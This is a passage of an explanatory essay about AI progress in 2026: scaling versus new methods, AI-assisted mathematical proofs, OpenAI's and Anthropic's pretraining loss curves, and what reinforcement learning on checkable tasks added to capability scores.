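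Patel answered Sutton by noting that early models struggled with basic arithmetic, while later ones could solve most kinds of problem in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that a problem with only one solution is a poor test of generalisation, because a model that solves it has had no chance to generalise badly. Patel then brought up programming, where many solutions work and models were increasingly choosing designs that experienced developers liked. Sutton accepted that this might happen but credited researchers, who adjust models until the models generalise well. Sutton said that nothing in the training algorithm itself favours a solution that generalises over one that doesn't.

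If Sutton is right, better generalisation comes from better methods, not from scale. Slow learning may also matter less for machines than for people because what one digital system learns can be copied to others, as Sutton pointed out in the same interview. That could make it worthwhile for a company to train one driving system on billions of simulated miles. Copying helps much less with the habits of a particular office or client, which each system would have to learn for itself.

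### The search for another architecture

Some heads of leading labs also expect new ideas to matter. In 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "I bet there is another new architecture to find", and expected it to be as large an improvement as the Transformer was over the LSTM. He said only that a better design probably exists, and a lab can believe that and still expect its present design to reach AGI more slowly or at greater cost. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, instead treats the remark as an admission that scaling will not lead to AGI, and contrasts it with Altman's claim fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

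Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put the chance that AGI still requires one or two big ideas at about 50%, according to the publication Transformer. It also reports that OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer architecture, to study new architectures.

Several companies have raised money to pursue alternatives:

| Company | Leading figure | Approach | Reported funding |
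|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | World models that predict the results of actions | Over $1 billion |
| World Labs | Fei-Fei Li | World models that generate interactive scenes | $1 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | Reinforcement learning without human examples | Over $1 billion |
| Odyssey | Oliver Cameron | World models | $310 million |
| Unreasonable Labs | Yuan Cao | Language models combined with symbolic reasoning | $13.5 million |

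Sutton and Javed have also founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning. Silver, a former student of Sutton's, led DeepMind's AlphaZero project, which beat the chess program Stockfish without training on any human games.

The funding shows that investors take the objections seriously, but it is not evidence that the alternatives work. Cameron compared today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2. They will need far more data to improve, and first-person video of everyday tasks is harder to collect than text, so some startups pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry. Several of the companies pursuing alternatives to language models still depend on scale.

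Cao questions scaling itself, doubting that a language model can invent anything truly new. Cao compares such a model to a net that developers can weave more densely without ever closing all the holes. In one demonstration, Unreasonable Labs' system designed a strong, light and flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. A reporter and an editor at Transformer gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, and it produced a similar design that looked passable to them. Scientists had already been publishing on such structures for decades. Open problems in mathematics are a better test of invention, because a model cannot copy their proofs from the literature.

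### The mathematical results of 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids. For about 90 years, mathematicians could not settle whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that it can, and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents, copies of a model working together, found the proof in 88 hours. In November, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster published a stronger result, with extensive help from AI.

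OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room is needed to turn a needle. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presents these results together with a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain computations must take.

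On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean long, and Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. In December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure (GeekRadar, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?*, 2026).

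These results overturn several sceptical predictions. Patel's sceptic said in 2023 that nobody had shown reinforcement learning could add to a model's underlying abilities, and that models could not correct their own reasoning. In 2024, Patel was still asking Anthropic's chief executive why models that knew so much had not connected ideas from different fields to make discoveries. Marcus wrote in 2025 that no company could produce more than mild improvements. Cao's doubt about invention is also harder to maintain, because the mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that proving the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly take a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

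Yet the proofs do not show that larger pretrained models are enough. After pretraining, developers train frontier models with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, including mathematical proofs. Transformer credits this stage with much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding, although most of the models' knowledge still comes from pretraining. The sceptic's estimate that a model able to write a scientific paper would need 10³⁵ FLOP supports the same conclusion. No developer has come close to that much training compute, so models reached research-level mathematics with less compute than pretraining alone would have required.

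Some of the systems also used a great deal of compute while searching for the proof. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, their combined running time was about 100 years. This compute counts as scale in a broad sense, but the scaling laws for training do not include it.

Large teams cannot explain every result, however. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro compute. The paper estimates that this cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result, which it considers far too little for a team of 10,000. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions, and 42% came with a complete Lean proof.

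Human guidance also contributed in some cases. Alpöge began looking for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a simpler setting, then steered the search towards one that could combine two ideas. Alpöge says Claude made an important suggestion near the end of the proof, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). To find out how much pretraining contributed, researchers would have to give the same problems to a model before and after reinforcement learning, with the same number of agents and the same help.

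### Learning on the job and tasks without a checkable answer

The proofs do little to answer Sutton, who had told Patel in 2025 that mathematics was different from learning about the physical world. A system looking for a proof has a goal and can work out the consequences of its assumptions by computation, but facts about the physical world, or about a particular workplace, have to come from experience. More recently, Sutton has complained that an assistant's parameters do not change as it works after training, though it may store notes about a user and read them later.

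In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agrees that this is a serious limitation. Patel says that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". A video editor gradually learns what a client likes, what the audience responds to and which mistakes to avoid. Few of these lessons appear in any training set, and most apply only to that job.

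Other tasks, including some in mathematics, are difficult because no program can check whether the result is good. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who finds very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts that progress has favoured work that is easy to verify, such as finding counterexamples, but notes that models solved a Millennium problem without the abilities Ord describes. Progress looks a little less restricted than Patel suggests, since only 78 of the 372 results in the October release were counterexamples and most of the others were general proofs. However, all of the results answered questions that people had already asked.

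Marcus predicted that progress would concentrate in subjects where answers can be checked, and that prediction has held up better than the claim that progress would be mild. Williams suggests that AI might keep solving the hardest problems in mathematics while struggling to plan a wedding.

Patel and Cindy Wu, one of his critics, disagree about how far developers can extend automatic checking. Wu argued that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague aims into measures that a model cannot cheat. Patel replied that good general measures already exist, such as loss on unseen text, or how quickly a system masters a video game it has never encountered. Another proposal was to train a model only on writing from before 1700 and see how soon it discovers general relativity. These measures might guide research into better learning methods, but they would not measure whether a model had edited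 a particular video well. Patel's answer therefore depends on better learning methods also helping with work that nobody can score.

### Surveys and forecasts

Expert opinion is weaker evidence than results, because experts may share assumptions and rarely mean the same thing by AGI. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people for a 2025 report on the future of AI research, and 76% of them thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. The wording does not specify whether reinforcement learning and teams of agents count as current approaches, and respondents answered before the mathematical results of 2026.

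Patel's forecasts show how one close observer responded to those results. In 2023, Patel gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that the sceptic was right. In 2025, Patel put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60%, according to a summary from the Limitless Podcast. In early 2026, Patel still thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, Patel expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

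Patel's new forecast is that AI will progress rapidly through new methods, not through scale alone, although finding those methods would take a great deal of compute. The forecast depends on AI research being like the kind of mathematics that models are good at, with clear measures of success and many unexploited combinations of existing ideas. If so, automated researchers would find the methods that current models lack, including ways to learn on the job.

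Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, puts the same chance above 50%. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence that AI could keep improving itself at research, over many rounds, with a fixed stock of compute and human data, as an explosion would require. Still, Erdil's forecast seems to have moved closer, since the title of a 2025 interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, listed as Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, implied a date in the 2050s. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, an alignment researcher, gives a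 one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down.

Some recent forecasts were too conservative, and others were too optimistic. Tao suggested that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem before the end of 2026. But Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025.

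## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's training records show

Arguments about scaling usually rest on finished models, which combine pretraining with everything the lab did afterwards. Only the labs know how good their base models (the networks that pretraining produces) are, and they rarely share those results. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of 13 base models going back to GPT-3.5. Anthropic published its own curve twelve days later. Neither curve includes each model's training compute, so both show when pretraining improved much more clearly than why it improved.

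### How OpenAI measures its base models

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many techniques of modern AI mostly make use of intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. Compression and prediction are equivalent because a program can give likely tokens short codes and unlikely tokens longer ones. A million tokens of code would compress to about 179 kilobytes at GPT-3.5's loss and about 164 kilobytes at GPT-4's.

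OpenAI's chart shows log-perplexity, another name for loss. It uses natural logarithms, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), so a log-perplexity of 0.91 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%.

The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code. A model can score well on public text by memorising it, but OpenAI knows its internal code is not on the web. Members of the GPT-4.5 team, quoted in the notes *GPT 4.5*, called the codebase their best held-out test and joked that "a model is its monorepo loss". A monorepo is a single repository holding all of a company's code.

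The table combines figures from OpenAI's post, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), with approximate values from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

| Model | Year | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| o1 | 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
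| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 | 41% |
| Model behind the first major mathematical results | 2026 | 0.76 | 47% |

*OpenAI 公开大模型 "困惑度" 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) lists the abilities that Pachocki connects to these levels. At 0.99 a model could hold a fluent conversation. At 0.91 it could reason effectively in steps, which made the later "o" series of reasoning models possible. Major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics came below 0.8, and at about 0.76 a model began to solve open problems that OpenAI's researchers had thought about for years. Pachocki expects further abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, including some that nobody yet has a test for.

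These pairings are weaker evidence than they look. Pachocki made them after seeing what each model could do, and nobody had predicted which ability would appear at which loss. The later models also had far more reinforcement learning than the earlier ones. A low loss may have been necessary for the mathematical results, but the chart cannot show that it was sufficient.

### The flat years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2

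Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but by less than 0.01 over the next two years, from GPT-4 to o3. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) extends the comparison to GPT-5.2, which came almost three years after GPT-4 and had a similar loss. Yet OpenAI's products improved greatly in the same period. The post concludes that almost all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

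A comparison of GPT-4o with o3 supports this. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they scored 127 and 149, respectively, on a capability index at roughly equal loss. So bigger or better pretraining did not drive the progress of OpenAI's best models for nearly three years. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the scaling claim, that capability rises because pretraining runs get larger.

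Pretraining research may still have advanced while the curve stayed flat. A lab that finds a more efficient recipe can use it to reach the same loss with a smaller model and less compute. Labs can also build several products on one base model. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places, as one would expect if OpenAI gave the same network different post-training. If so, the 13 points represent fewer than 13 separate attempts at pretraining.

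GPT-4.5 is the best evidence that scale still worked in those years. OpenAI made it much larger than its predecessors, and its loss, 0.876, was clearly the lowest of any OpenAI model of the period. But o3, which had a higher loss, scored 149 on the same capability index, while GPT-4.5 scored 137. The larger pretraining run improved prediction as expected, but it improved the product less than reinforcement learning did.

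According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.5's loss was about the same as GPT-4.5's. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss was far lower than both, and an unreleased model from November had a lower loss still.

### The sevenfold acceleration

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's data for the evaluator METR. Leaving out the unreleased model, they fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before that point and about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 would take about three years at the earlier rate and about five or six months at the later one.

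Scaling laws alone would suggest that loss should fall more slowly over time, not faster. Under OpenAI's 2020 law, each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by about 11%, so each reduction is smaller than the last. From GPT-4's 0.91, the first tenfold increase would lower loss by 0.10, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.08. If a lab's compute grew by the same factor every year, its loss curve should therefore flatten. It would flatten further if loss cannot fall below some minimum. For loss to fall faster, compute must have grown much faster than before, or each unit of compute must have become more effective.

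The factor of 7.1 is uncertain. METR later gave a range of about four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The result depends heavily on the baseline. METR's earlier line starts at GPT-3.5 and so includes the large fall to GPT-4. Without that fall, the early slope would be close to zero and the acceleration even larger.

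Counting only new records gives a smaller figure, because part of the fall in early 2026 only brought OpenAI's newer models back to a level that GPT-4.5 had already reached. GPT-4.5 lowered OpenAI's best loss by 0.034 in a little under two years, or roughly 0.018 a year. If the 0.76 model dates from about September 2026, when OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, the best loss then fell by 0.116 in about 19 months, or 0.073 a year, which is four times as fast.

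### Whether the curve is an artefact

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase reports this concern and doubts it, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges how little held-out text it used. Every model faced the same text, so an unlucky choice of files would affect them all. A small sample may over-represent one kind of code, and a model whose training data happened to include similar code would then look better than it is.

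The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, also changed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one called cl100k, and GPT-4o used its successor, o200k. It is unclear whether OpenAI adjusted for this. Log-perplexity is the average loss per token, so it depends on how many tokens a file is split into. Suppose a file takes 1,000 tokens with the old tokenizer and 950 with the new one. A model with an average loss of 0.91 on the old tokens has a total loss of 910. If a new model predicts the file equally well, its total is also 910, but its average rises to 0.96, so the change of tokenizer could hide a real improvement.

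The tokenizer change could therefore have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It does not explain why loss stayed level from GPT-4o to o3, or why loss fell so quickly in 2026, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

Loss can also diverge from ability for reasons unrelated to sampling. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite on any text that contains a Z. Less extreme changes, such as a different training objective, could shift a real loss curve without much changing what the model can do.

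A measurement problem seems unlikely to explain the whole break, because the models of 2026 also did things that earlier models could not. The size of the break is much less certain than its existence, though.

### Possible causes of the fall

More compute is the simplest explanation, but the loss curve is little help in testing it, because two rough estimates of the compute required differ widely. Under OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, going from GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 to 0.76 would take about 17 times the compute, which a lab with a good deal of unused hardware might manage. GPT-4.5's results suggest a much higher figure. Its team described a convention in which each full GPT number stands for a hundredfold increase in compute, so half a number would be about tenfold. If GPT-4.5 followed that convention, ten times GPT-4's compute lowered loss by only 0.034. At that rate, the fall to 0.76 would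 have taken more than 1,000 times GPT-4.5's compute in under two years, which is not plausible.

If the second calculation is right, methods or data must have improved a great deal. But that calculation also has weaknesses, because the change of tokenizer may have hidden some of GPT-4.5's gain, and GPT-4.5's training may have used compute inefficiently. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 60, and OpenAI could resolve the difference by publishing one number for each model.

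Better data could produce the same fall in loss. Raschka suggests that some gains in pretraining may come from choices such as how much code to include. OpenAI's test consists entirely of code, so a larger share of code in training would probably lower the loss on it more than on novels or medical papers. Because OpenAI published results only for code, readers can't tell from the curve whether the model got better at predicting text in general or just code.

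AI may also have begun to speed up the research. Pachocki says that models already contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms, but he expects an "avalanche" of fundamental advances no earlier than 2027. The timing also suggests that this was not the main cause of the first improvements. A large training run lasts three or four months and post-training follows it, so the research behind a model released in early 2026 was mostly complete in 2025, when AI agents were much weaker. Help from AI more plausibly explains the later part of the fall.

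A post by gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, proposes a more ordinary explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out. On this account, OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Meanwhile, its researchers kept finding improvements and its stock of hardware kept growing, but the company could not use either in a successful large run. Once it solved its problems, it applied the accumulated research and compute together. The curve would then appear to accelerate suddenly even if the work had continued at a steady human pace.

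Some evidence fits this account well. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to METR's breakpoint. gw guesses that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model with the same pretraining, produced the Navier–Stokes proof. That would date the model to five or six months after Spud, long enough for another large run or several overlapping ones on more hardware. gw presents the account as the hypothesis to beat, not as established fact.

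GPT-5.5's level also supports the catch-up explanation. If a 2026 model only matched the loss GPT-4.5 had reached about a year earlier, the first part of the fall was a recovery. Catching up is a less convincing explanation for the whole of the later fall, from 0.876 to 0.76, unless OpenAI had collected far more unused improvements than GPT-4.5 contained. The two accounts also make different predictions. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, the slope should become shallower once the backlog runs out. The unreleased November model continued the fall, but one more point is not enough to settle the question.

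### Why capability scores did not jump

METR found no matching acceleration in early 2026 in two benchmark indexes, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and its own METR Capability Index. Both should have accelerated if loss tracked capability closely.

On 5 December, the METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered a possible explanation in a research note, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text they write while working on a problem. A model that makes better use of a long chain of reasoning can score higher with almost no change in its base model's loss. Both indexes let models use output tokens flexibly, so their scores reflect this ability as well as the quality of the base model. The researchers think the relative contribution of the two has shifted over time at OpenAI. Better reasoning could have raised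 scores while loss was flat, and better base models could have contributed more from 2026 on, without a break in the overall trend. METR describes such notes as unfinished work that has had less review than its reports.

The timing of OpenAI's earlier progress is consistent with this. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), an ongoing thread, finds that OpenAI's ECI trend became about twice as steep around the introduction of reasoning models in 2024. OpenAI then led the field for a time while the loss of its base models barely changed, so its lead must have come mainly from something other than better pretraining.

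### Anthropic's curve

Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, published Anthropic's figures on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The loss curve begins with Claude 1 in 2023 and ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. Loss drops sharply with the November model, which scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

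The heights of the two curves cannot be compared, because each lab tests on its own code, and one company's code may be more repetitive, and so easier to predict, than the other's. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, adds that the labs use their own units. A lower number for one lab would therefore not show that it is better at pretraining. Readers can compare only how each curve changes over time, and even that depends on the test code, since some kinds of code leave more room for improvement.

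According to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. This is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

Comparing the two labs suggests that the acceleration has both an industry-wide cause and one specific to OpenAI. OpenAI's long plateau and abrupt fall look like the result of its own problem, such as failed training runs, so its sevenfold figure is a poor estimate for the field. But Anthropic's weaker acceleration leaves room for a wider cause, such as new chips or AI-assisted research, which should speed up both labs.

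Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan argues that it misses much of what makes models capable because it leaves out reinforcement learning. Large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic produced big gains on capability indexes but almost no change in loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI, the capability index in Kaplan's post. Kaplan also objects that a lab can change its model's loss by changing how it sets up training or formats the test. Both posts are part of a debate over whether labs should limit how low their models' loss may go. Larsen and colleagues support such a limit as one measure among several.

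The Sonnet scores support the point well for models with the same level of pretraining. They do not show that pretraining is unimportant, and the strongest models of late 2026 have both much lower loss and more reinforcement learning. Pachocki could reply that a better base model makes reinforcement learning more effective. The published figures are not enough to separate the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning, because no lab has released the score of a new base model with an old model's post-training.

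### What training compute would add

Anthropic has given one partial figure for compute. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and another author of the 2020 paper, wrote that people tend to overestimate how much compute Anthropic's models need. As 机器之心 reports, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. This counts against the idea that Anthropic reached the frontier simply through enormous training runs. But the figure is only an upper limit, so compute could have grown tenfold from one model to the next and still stayed below it.

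Exact training compute figures would show how much of a model's improvement came from compute and how much from a better recipe. Raschka has asked for OpenAI's chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis instead of the date. Suppose that with a lab's old recipe, 10²⁵ FLOP gives a loss of 0.90 and 10²⁶ FLOP gives 0.84. If a new model also needs 10²⁶ FLOP to reach 0.84, compute explains the whole improvement. If it needs only 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the new recipe is 5 times as compute-efficient, and the remaining factor of 2 is extra compute. The same calculation for OpenAI's 2026 models would test gw's account directly, because it would separate the effect of suddenly using idle hardware from the effect of a research backlog.

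Loss on a fixed test would not show how much of the efficiency gain came from methods and how much from data. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) avoided this measure when comparing models trained on different datasets, because a model can score well just by training on text that resembles the test, even if its design is no better. Results on several kinds of unseen text would help narrow down the cause. If loss fell on code but hardly changed on history books, the training mixture would be the likely cause. If it fell by similar amounts everywhere, a better design, better data across the board, or more compute would be more likely. To separate design from data, the lab would still have to train a model with the old design on the new data, and another with the new design on the old data.

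Comparing labs would also require a common test. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared dataset. Measuring loss per character instead of per token would remove most of the distortion from different tokenizers. If labs also published their training compute, outsiders could see whether the lab with the better base model had used more compute or had a more efficient recipe.

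Even that would not explain why the three Sonnet models improved, since their loss stayed nearly constant. The relevant facts are how much compute Anthropic used for their reinforcement learning and which tasks it trained them on, but it has published neither.

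## What reinforcement learning added from 2024 on

Several OpenAI and Anthropic models improved a great deal while the loss of their base models hardly changed. The main new ingredient in those years was reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. OpenAI brought it to market with o1 in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight model, and published its training method.

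### How reasoning training works

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical setup. They used about 53,000 mathematics problems and repeated this cycle thousands of times:

1. Draw 48 problems from the set.
2. Have the model write 16 attempts at each problem. An attempt has up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning, followed by a solution of up to 2,048 tokens.
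3. Have a program check each final answer and give it a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. Subtract the average reward of the 16 attempts from each attempt's own reward. The difference is the attempt's "advantage".
5. Adjust the parameters so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and the tokens in the others less likely.

Suppose the model solves a problem in 4 of its 16 attempts. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Tasks are therefore useful only while the model solves them some of the time, and a lab needs harder ones as its model improves.

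Reinforcement learning doesn't require anyone to write out reasoning for the model to imitate. The model tends to be right more often when it works in steps, checks an intermediate result or abandons a bad approach, so training makes these habits more common. They also use more tokens. Khatri and colleagues had to cut off very long attempts by inserting a phrase that ends the reasoning, because otherwise the length can grow until training becomes unstable.

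Longer reasoning increases the compute needed for each answer. A model performs roughly 2 FLOP per parameter for every token it writes, so a 100-billion-parameter model needs about 6 × 10¹³ FLOP for a direct answer of 300 tokens. Reasoning for 12,288 tokens before answering adds about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, roughly 40 times the compute of the direct answer.

Reinforcement learning (RL) used little compute at first. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL for R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, equal to 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Labs then quickly increased the amount. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

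### What GPT-4o and o3 isolate

The cleanest public comparison of models with and without this training comes from OpenAI. oaoage lists the models' losses next to their scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Log-perplexity of the base model | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

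o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that every 5 points correspond to a doubling of the length of task a model can complete, so o3 could handle tasks about 20 times as long. Better pretraining, as measured by loss on OpenAI's code, cannot explain much of that gain. Lorica credits much of it to reinforcement learning.

GPT-4o and o1 may share a base network, which would make them an even better-controlled comparison, and their scores differ by 15.5 points. Going from o1 to o3 added only 6.5 points for more than ten times the RL compute. That looks like diminishing returns, although OpenAI surely changed other things between the two models.

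Equal loss rules out only one explanation. OpenAI may also have fine-tuned o3 on better examples, given it better tasks or taught it to use tools, and o3 writes far more before it answers. The comparison cannot separate these causes or show whether reinforcement learning would have worked as well on a weaker base model. Raschka describes the stages as complementary, with pretraining giving the model knowledge, post-training letting it access that knowledge, and the "harness" (the software and tools around the model) letting it apply what it knows.

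GPT-4.5's larger pretraining run raised its score only 10 points above GPT-4o's, but its base model might also have beaten o3 if it had been given o3's post-training.

### How much comes from longer answers

Some of o3's advantage over GPT-4o must come from compute used while answering, but the share is hard to determine because reasoning training changes what a model can do with extra tokens. In an invented example, an older model scores 127 with short answers and 129 when allowed to write at length, while a newer one scores 133 and 149. Training alone adds 6 points and length alone adds 2, but together they add 22, so 14 points come from the interaction between them. Researchers could measure this interaction in real models by limiting their reasoning to various lengths. METR's explanation for the gap between loss and capability scores, as Techkoll reports it, relies on the same effect.

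A related worry is that labs achieved recent progress by spending ever more to run their models. A post discussed on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that most recent progress probably did not come from unsustainable growth in these costs. A commenter there suggests checking whether the cost of a task doubles faster than the length of task models can complete. Longer tasks should cost more even if models become no less efficient. If models progress from one-hour to four-hour tasks and the cost per task rises from $2 to $8, an hour's work still costs $2. If the cost per task rises to $32, an hour's work costs $8, four times as much as before, and some of the progress came from the extra spending.

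Passing this check would show that the progress is affordable. Longer answers could still have contributed a lot to it, since cheaper chips and smaller models could keep costs down even if answers became ten times as long.

### The faster trend since 2024

One pair of models could be a fluke, so the trend across many models matters more. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures:

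| Measure | What it covers | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many benchmarks combined | Yes |
| METR time horizon | Length of task a model completes half the time | Yes |
| Combined mathematics index | School competition problems to research-level mathematics | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Unusual machine-learning programming tasks | No |

For each measure, Epoch AI compared eight ways of describing progress: a straight line, a line that could bend once, a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five curves that accelerate continuously, including one that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each to the models released up to a certain date, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added another release and repeated. This is a tougher test than checking which curve best matches the past, because a flexible curve can match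 the past well and still predict badly.

Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best across the three measures that accelerated. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. Several continuously accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for any particular shape of trend.

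The speed-up also can't be attributed to reinforcement learning (RL) alone because, as Epoch AI points out, labs began to use more RL, more compute for answers and explicit reasoning within the same few months. The three measures of progress are not fully independent, since all of them lean towards programming and mathematics. Programs can check answers in those fields and labs have trained hardest on them, so progress may not have sped up as much elsewhere.

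WeirdML V2 is the exception. Epoch AI found no acceleration on it, which may indicate a limit to the gains from reasoning training. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, conditions that recent RL training has not focused on. If reasoning training had improved every ability equally, progress on WeirdML V2 should have accelerated too. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change reliably.

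The date of the break also doesn't clearly match o1's release. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that frontier ECI scores rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. That change came five months before o1, while METR's time horizon changed pace in October, just after o1. The April date may be partly an effect of the method, which fits two lines that must meet. Such a fit can't represent a sudden jump, so it can start the steeper line too early to compensate.

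The faster pace continued. On Epoch AI's scores, the frontier rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, again about 15 points a year.

### One speed-up for each lab

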